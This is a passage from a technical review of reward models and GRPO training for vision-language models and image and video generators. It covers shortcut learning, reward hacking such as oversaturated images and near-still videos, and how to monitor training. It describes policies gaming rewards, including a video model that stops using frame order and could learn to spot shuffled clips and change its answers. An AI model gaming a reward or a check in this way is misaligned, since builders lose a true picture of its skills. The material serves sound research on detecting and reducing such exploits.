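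A model can also earn a reward for a correct answer without using the visual skill that the builder wants to train. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos. The test had 640 questions about the order of events, each with five possible answers. Xu asked each question once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled, and measured how often the answer stayed the same.

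At first about three quarters of the answers stayed the same. Between steps 16 and 24 the share rose sharply, to about 91%, and a second run with another random seed gave almost the same curve. Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. These are the later levels at three penalty strengths:

| Penalty strength | Answers unchanged by shuffling (%) | Accuracy (%) |
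|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 |

At strength 1 the effect did reverse. The share of unchanged answers rose to 89% and then fell as training continued. Xu compares this to hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, but points out that a real test would require raising the penalty and then lowering it within one run.

The same penalty worked better when it started early. Xu applied it for 50 steps from each of three checkpoints. The share fell to 60% when the penalty started before the sharp rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. The run that reversed lasted 150 steps, though, so a late penalty might also work with more time.

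The fall in accuracy is a serious problem. Xu suggests that the penalty mostly removed accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. The reward formula offers a simpler explanation:

| Response in the correct format | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes when frames are shuffled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, stays the same | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

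At both strengths, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one that stays correct when the frames are shuffled. Some questions may be answerable from a single frame, and on those the policy could raise its reward by answering wrongly. A strength below 0.9 would have given every correct answer a higher reward than a wrong one. Because the penalty and the test use the same kind of shuffling, the policy could also have learned to recognise shuffled videos and change its answer.

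*Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR through the Lens of Perceptual Uncertainty* (Liang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a more convincing test, which replaced the key part of each video with a generated clip so the original answer became wrong and "None of the above" became right. During ordinary GRPO training, the policy's rate of choosing the original answer on the altered videos moved closer to its rate on the real videos.

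They also measured the policy's uncertainty with and without the video. Both the uncertainty with the video and the gap between the two measurements shrank, which they interpret as the video contributing less. The gap alone is hard to interpret because it can shrink even when the video removes a larger share of the uncertainty. For example, if uncertainty falls from 1.5 to 0.8 without the video and from 1.0 to 0.5 with it, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, but the share removed by the video rises from 33% to 38%.

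The remedy changes how much each token counts in training. In responses with a positive advantage, tokens count for more if their probabilities depend on the order of the frames. The method also compares correct and incorrect responses to find the tokens that matter for the reasoning. The weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so they can't turn a reward for a correct answer into a penalty. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average over six video benchmarks was 68.7%, against 65.5% with GRPO. Removing the part that uses shuffled frames lowered accuracy by 2 points. The policy also became better at rejecting the original answers on altered videos, so it relied more on the video without losing accuracy.

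Changing the training questions can help too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* replaced all the training images in a geometry dataset with plain grey ones. When tested with real images, policies trained on the grey ones still showed about half the normal improvement at three billion parameters and nearly four fifths at seven billion. In longer training with real images, the three-billion-parameter policy's geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score at finding named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

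The researchers then wrote questions that a policy can't answer without searching the image, such as asking for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. They kept GRPO and a simple reward for correctness and format. On new plots with more points than any in training, the seven-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images gave almost none of this gain.

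### What to monitor during training

The first check, which requires no training, is to write a few typical responses to a prompt, including a correct answer, a wrong one, a needless refusal and a generic template, and compute the reward for each. This would have exposed the loophole in the outcome-only reward and the preference for wrong answers in Xu's penalty. With a learned reward model, the check can reveal only the exploits that someone thinks to try.

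The builder also needs a few hundred test prompts that are kept out of training, including some ambiguous ones. For each prompt, the builder saves two responses from the starting model. Comparing the two shows how often the judge rates one response worse when training has changed nothing. If that happens 20% of the time, a result of 26% rated worse after training is much less alarming.

The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and should not contribute to the reward. It needs the image, and it should compare each pair of responses in both orders without being told which is newer. People should check a sample of its verdicts, especially on prompts where its verdict conflicts with the reward.

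At each checkpoint, the most useful cases for someone to read in full are those where the reward rose but the response went from acceptable to unacceptable. It also helps to read the highest-scoring responses together and count repeated openings and phrases, because a habit like starting with "Okay" only shows up across many responses. With 300 prompts, judging each pair of old and new responses in both orders takes 600 comparisons per checkpoint, which is modest next to the 2,048 responses in a training batch of 256 prompts with eight responses each.

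The same prompts can show whether the policy still uses the image. As with reward models, the clearest test is to alter the image so that the right answer changes.

Early checkpoints should be close together. In Xu's runs the main change took about eight steps, so a builder who tested every 100 steps would have missed the period when a penalty worked best. Tracking how far the policy has drifted from the starting model isn't enough. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good, and a policy can exploit a flaw with only a small change in its wording.

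If new failures keep increasing while the reward rises, the builder should return to the last good checkpoint and correct the reward before continuing. Adding the monitoring judge's verdict to the reward would lead the policy to exploit that judge's errors as well, and the builder would then need another judge for monitoring.

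## Does the guidance carry over to generated images, video, audio and robots?

The guidance carries over only in part. The BaseReward study tested reward models for policies that read images and write text. For policies that generate images or video, the advice on data and model size mostly holds, but the case for a plain scalar model is weaker, and at least one change to the Bradley-Terry loss seems to help. The image and video studies offer only indirect guidance for audio and robots.

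GRPO works on image generators in much the same way as on text models. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. Those steps are normally deterministic, which leaves GRPO no probabilities to adjust, so researchers add a little fresh noise at each step. The reward model scores only the finished images, and every step that led to an image gets that image's advantage.

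### What image generators learn to exploit

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, alone and combined. One was HPS, a small model trained on people's choices between images, which mostly measures visual appeal. Another was an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

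Each reward biased the images. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the other two led to simple scenes with centred objects and little variety. For the prompt "two mugs and a bowl of oranges on a kitchen table", HPS would reward glowing oranges, and the detector would reward three clearly separated objects on a bare table.

The table gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a test that GPT-4o grades. Scores are out of 100, and the overall score is 70% prompt match, 20% realism and 10% visual appeal:

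| Reward | Prompt match | Realism | Visual appeal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 46.9 |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Object detector | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 46.9 |
| Prompt-matching model | 44.2 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 48.5 |
| HPS and detector | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 51.6 |
| HPS, detector and artefact check | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 52.3 |

HPS alone made the images prettier but lowered the other two grades. Combining it with the detector improved all three, a better result than the paper's description of a partial remedy might suggest. But the images were still oversaturated and still had duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Combining two rewards can offset their biases, but it can't correct an error that neither one penalizes.

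The damage also depended on the generator. With the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, which started out much worse, HPS alone raised all three grades and increased the overall score from 27.8 to 35.9.

To test the shared blind spot, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible structural errors and the other didn't. HPS preferred the clean image 53% of the time, which is close to chance. ImageReward, the best existing reward model, preferred it 68% of the time. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

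Their remedy, which doesn't require training the model's weights, is to ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "no" as an extra reward. An automatic procedure rewrites the question using images that the current wording gets wrong, and keeps the versions that work best. With about 200 example images, the resulting check got 80% of the pairs right. That figure would be optimistic if some images from those pairs were also used to tune the question.

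Adding the check to HPS and the detector raised realism by almost 8 points and lowered visual appeal by almost 9, while prompt match stayed the same. The overall score rose by only 0.6 points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a builder cares about bright colours, but the check takes little effort to try.

### A scalar model for one skill

A scalar reward model can also learn to judge what other reward models miss if it is trained on the right pairs. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* describes SpatialScore, which uses the same backbone and basic loss as BaseReward but judges only where things are in the image.

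For the training data, GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations and then changed one or more of them, for example by moving a mug from the left of the bowl to the right. The same generator drew both images in a pair, so their styles are similar. People discarded pairs where the first image didn't follow its prompt or the second had the same layout as the first. This left 80,000 pairs.

On 365 test pairs made in the same way as its training data, SpatialScore was right 95.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.1%, GPT-5 89.0%, and HPSv3, a newer relative of HPS, 65.2%. The standard error is about one point, so SpatialScore and Gemini are effectively tied. The test also favours SpatialScore because it resembles the training data. Still, SpatialScore has seven billion parameters and matched a far larger model, while its backbone scored only 60.2% without the training.

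The researchers then used SpatialScore to train the generator FLUX.1-dev. On DPG-Bench, a test of long prompts, the generator's score for spatial relations rose from 87.1 to 93.2 and its overall score from 82.9 to 85.0. Scores improved in four of the benchmark's five main categories but fell from 89.5 to 86.4 in the fifth, labelled "other".

A rule-based reward did much worse. It came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector and a colour classifier to check images against prompts such as "a photo of A left of B". Training FLUX.1-dev on this reward raised its TIIF-Bench score for basic relations from 76.9 to 85.1 on short prompts, but lowered it from 75.8 to 57.7 on the long versions. Its overall DPG-Bench score dropped to 57.0.

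This seems to conflict with the advice to check answers by rule wherever possible. With a maths question the rule compares two answers, but here it depends on a detector that makes mistakes when one object partly hides another. However, the GenEval run also used short template prompts while the SpatialScore run used long descriptions, and that difference alone might explain the loss on long prompts. Training with SpatialScore on the GenEval prompts would show how much the reward itself matters.

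The same paper has a useful trick for groups in which most images are good. The average reward in such a group is high, so a good image can fall just below it and get a negative advantage. The researchers generated 24 images per prompt but trained on only the six best and the six worst. This halved the computation for updating the generator and gave about the same results, or slightly better ones.

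### Written judgements for generated images

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) argues for reasoning instead. Its model, UnifiedReward-Flex, writes out a comparison of two images. It always considers how well they match the prompt, their visual quality and their aesthetics, and adds criteria that suit the prompt. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical beast, it added a category for whether the scene told that story.

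The model first learned to imitate 90,000 written judgements by GPT-5.2. It then trained on pairs of its own judgements, preferring the one that reached the right verdict or, if both did, the one with better reasoning.

The study is valuable because it reports both benchmark accuracy and training results for six reward models. The first two columns of scores are the reward models' accuracy on image pairs. The next two show how well FLUX.1-dev followed prompts after training with each one:

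| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | UniGenBench | GenEval | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 59.4 | 62.2 | |
| HPSv2 (scalar) | 68.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.4 | |
| PickScore (scalar) | 70.0 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 102 |
| HPSv3 (scalar) | 70.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 103 |
| UnifiedReward (generative) | 71.5 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 109 |
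| UnifiedReward-Think (reasoning) | 72.3 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 124 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex (reasoning) | 73.4 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 143 |

Here the benchmarks predicted the training results well. The reward models rank in the same order in every column of scores, except that PickScore and HPSv3 swap places on UniGenBench. Training with each of the three scalar models made the generator worse at following prompts, although it raised automatic scores for image quality.

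Despite its reasoning, UnifiedReward-Flex made each training step only 40% longer than PickScore did, presumably because generating the images takes up most of the step. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for scalar models here than it was for BaseReward.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model type, because the reward models also differ in age, backbone and training data. UnifiedReward-Flex turned comparisons between images into win rates, while the scalar models apparently scored each image separately. The training prompts also came from UniGenBench, where the gain was almost 15 points, compared with 7 on GenEval and 3 on T2I-CompBench. With the stronger generator FLUX.2-klein, the UniGenBench gain was only 2.6 points.

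Results from other papers make the scalar type look better. Three of them report GenEval scores for FLUX.1-dev before and after training, each under its own settings:

| Reward model | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialScore | Scalar | 65 | 78 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Reasoning, compares pairs | 62 | 70 |
| Thinking Reward Model | Reasoning, scores one image | 66 | 73 |

The largest gain came from the scalar model, SpatialScore. The comparison is uneven, because GenEval tests counting, colours and positions, which suits SpatialScore, and the prompts and settings also differed. Still, the poor results of HPS and PickScore don't show that a scalar model can't train an image generator. Those models learned general taste and may have lacked suitable data.

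### Win rates instead of scores

UnifiedReward-Flex gets its win rates from *Pref-GRPO*. If a group has G images, the judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is

win rate = comparisons won / (G − 1)

The paper gives two arguments for this. Saying which of two similar images is better is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score. The win rate also ignores the size of score differences, and GRPO would otherwise magnify the tiny ones.

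The second argument needs qualifying. Win rates do prevent one image with an extreme score from dominating the group, but as with R1-Reward's verdicts, a consistent ranking gives the same advantages whether the images differ enormously or hardly at all. The method therefore helps only if the judge is more reliable than the scalar scores on close pairs.

Some judges change their choice when the order of the images is reversed. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed general-purpose models the same pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs, and even Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed it in 25.5%. The number of comparisons is a drawback here too. To compare every pair, the nine images per prompt that Wang and colleagues used need 36 comparisons, and a group of 24 would need 276.

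Pairwise rewards did worse than BaseReward's scores in the experiment with written answers but better than scalar scores here. Neither comparison used the same judge for both kinds of reward. A fairer test would use UnifiedReward-Flex's backbone to score images in one run and compare them in another.

### Accuracy that didn't improve training

Bai and colleagues score each image separately. Their nine-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model first writes a checklist for the image, typically with 8 to 14 points when it judges generated images. It marks each point as met or not, then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained the model on 48,000 examples with written checklists, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 preference pairs.

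In that second stage, a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model kept rising as the gap between the two images' scores grew, even when their order was already right, so the scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. The researchers replaced it with a threshold. The model evaluates each image eight times, and each evaluation of the better image earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the worse image's average by a set margin.

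If the worse image averages 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale and the margin is 0.05, scoring the better image 0.95 earns no more reward than scoring it 0.60, so training doesn't encourage exaggerated scores.

The model's headline accuracy on the image-generation task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 is 67.9%, but this excludes the 20.7% of pairs where it gave both images the same score. Counting each tie as half right lowers the accuracy to 63.9%. The original Qwen3.5-9B, with no reward training, scored 64.5% when it compared the images directly. A tie does less harm than a wrong ranking in GRPO, because the two images get the same advantage.

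The most informative test compares this model with the 72-billion-parameter version of EditScore, the editing reward model from Luo and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used each to train the same image editor, SenseNova-U1.5, with identical settings:

| Reward model | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (editing) | ImgEdit | GEdit-Bench (English) | GEdit-Bench (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 4.30 | 8.20 | 8.19 |
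| EditScore-72B | 53.3 | 4.51 | 8.31 | 8.37 |
| Thinking Reward Model | 58.2 | 4.52 | 8.33 | 8.34 |

The Thinking Reward Model led on every reward benchmark in the paper, but the editor trained with it performed the same as the one trained with EditScore. It is still preferable because it is smaller and needs far less memory. After 300 training steps, the spread of its scores within a group had also shrunk by 15%, compared with 50% for EditScore. That might matter in a longer run, when an editor trained on scores that are too similar could run out of useful signal.

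Comparisons between papers are just as mixed. When *Trust Your Critic* trained the generator SD3.5-Medium with its own eight-billion-parameter reward model, the generator scored 0.77 on GenEval and 87.2 on DPG-Bench. Trained with the Thinking Reward Model, the same generator scored lower on both, at 0.72 and 86.2, but about a point higher on the short prompts of TIIF-Bench.

### Does size matter more for images and video?

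Larger reward models are more accurate here too, with most of the gain below eight billion parameters. UnifiedReward-Flex scored 64.6% on generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2 with 2 billion parameters, 68.5% with 4 billion, 69.2% with 8 billion and 69.9% with 32 billion. SpatialScore rose from 89.1% with 3 billion to 95.8% with 7 billion, and improved only slightly at larger sizes.

*RewardDance* (2025) makes the strongest case for going further. It asks a vision-language model whether an image or video is good enough and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. It scaled this model from 1 to 26 billion parameters and added task instructions, reference examples and written reasoning. It reports that scaling in these ways consistently improved the reward and the image and video generators trained with it.

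As with text models, a reward model's effect on training matters more than its benchmark accuracy. But Wang and colleagues used only their eight-billion-parameter version for training, so their results can't confirm the finding. A builder with enough hardware should test a larger model in a short training run before ruling it out.

### Labels, heads and losses for video

Video is harder to label because two clips may have different faults at different moments. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge one video at a time instead of comparing clips. The annotators marked each video as pass or fail on three questions: whether bodies and objects keep a plausible shape, whether the motion obeys physics, and whether the video matches the prompt.

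Five annotators labeled the same sample using both methods. Their agreement was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither figure is high, but pass or fail, the simpler question, gave clearly more consistent labels.

The researchers then paired any passing video with any failing one, even from different prompts. This did not reduce accuracy compared with using pairs from the same prompt, and it let them use prompts for which they had only one video. It should also make scores more comparable between prompts, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt now changes the loss.

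#### A loss that includes ties

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss places no limit on how far apart two good videos can score. One passing video might score far above the rest because of some irrelevant feature, and a generator would learn to copy that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of passing videos and treated them as ties:

tie loss = −½ log sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂) − ½ log sigmoid(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

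The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The researchers left out pairs of failing videos because one failure can be much worse than another.

They trained reward models with several losses and used each to train the generator HunyuanVideo with a version of GRPO. Human fidelity covers anatomy, clothing and identity. Motion quality is the score of another reward model, VideoAlign:

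| Loss | Reward model accuracy (%) | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 84.3 | −0.10 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.6 | 86.9 | 0.17 |
| With ties between all equal labels | 77.8 | 87.0 | 0.07 |
| With ties between passing videos | 78.3 | 90.0 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus a pass-or-fail penalty | 78.3 | 88.3 | 0.12 |

The accuracies are all within a point of one another, but the best loss more than doubled Bradley-Terry's gain in human fidelity. The last row is the clearest evidence against relying on accuracy. The extra penalty left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average gap between passing and failing videos by a fifth, and the resulting generator was worse.

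It is less certain that the new loss reduces reward hacking. The top-ranked videos in each group got smaller advantages with it, which fits the researchers' explanation, but they didn't identify a particular exploit and show that it became less common. The gain in human fidelity appeared with two different reward heads, though the paper reports no repeated runs. Ties also suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hand has the right shape, better than questions of degree, such as how well a video matches a prompt.

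Wang and colleagues give a more concrete example of an exploit. When they trained the video generator Wan2.1 with VideoReward, a Bradley-Terry model, image quality rose from 64.9 to 66.5, but the score for the amount of motion fell from 58.6 to 41.6. Nearly still videos probably have fewer visible faults. When they used UnifiedReward-Flex instead, the motion score rose to 70.8.

#### Reading several layers

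SoliReward also replaces the simple reward head with one that draws on several of the backbone's layers. A small attention module uses a learned query to extract information from one of the middle layers. The result becomes the query for the next selected layer, and so on. A second module reads the final layer separately, and the head computes the score from the sum of the two modules' outputs. The idea is that some layers hold more detail about visual faults and others more about the meaning of the scene.

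On shape and physics, the layered head scored 80.1% on videos from unfamiliar generators, against 78.7% for a linear head and 78.5% for the probability of "yes", which *RewardDance* uses. On prompt matching, the two simpler methods gave many videos exactly the same score. The layered head avoided this, but its accuracy was only 60.3%.

How much the layered head helps depends on the backbone and the choice of layers. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the "yes" method did poorly on shape and physics too, scoring 40.8% on videos from unfamiliar generators, while the layered head scored 74% to 77%. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the layered head ranged from about one point below the "yes" method to almost two points above it. The training loss mattered more than the head. Adding ties to the "yes" method raised human fidelity from 86.7 to 88.6, while switching to the layered head without ties raised it only to 86.9.

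Lian and colleagues didn't test BaseReward's two-layer SiLU head, but their results fit Li and colleagues' finding that the last layer isn't always the best one to read.

### Sound, 3D objects, agents and robots

None of these studies covers sound, 3D objects, software agents or robots, so the following points are inferences.

The pass-or-fail labels should suit many robot tasks, such as putting a cup on a shelf, because the robot either succeeds or fails. They suit speech only in part. A listener can check whether a voice spoke the right words, but how natural it sounded is a matter of degree, so treating all passing recordings as ties would discard useful information.

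Reward models for agents and robots need to score how a task was done as well as the final result. A robot might knock over a vase before putting the cup on the shelf, and a reward model that is given only the last frame would miss that. Scoring speed also matters less on a physical robot, because each attempt already takes time and someone may have to reset the scene. This makes it easier to justify a slower reward model that makes fewer mistakes.

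Specialised tests exist, such as Agent-RewardBench for agents and RoboReward for robots. Two different benchmarks are called Omni-RewardBench, so scores under that name may not be comparable.

### Which recommendations hold for images and video

The table sorts the earlier advice by what these studies found. "Untested" means that none of them made the comparison.

| Advice | Generated images | Generated video |
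|---|---|---|
| Use a scalar model for training | Mixed: general scalar models did badly, but SpatialScore did well | Mixed: SoliReward did well, but VideoReward reduced motion |
| Use a two-layer SiLU head | Untested | Untested, though reading several layers beat simpler heads |
| Add data for missing skills | Supported by SpatialScore | Supported by SoliReward |
| Add text-only pairs | Untested | Untested |
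| Leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged | Untested for scalar models | Contradicted by SoliReward |
| Stay below 10 billion parameters | Supported for accuracy, but *RewardDance* found benefits from larger models | The same |
| Average several reward models | Supported for rewards that measure different things, untested for similar models | Untested |
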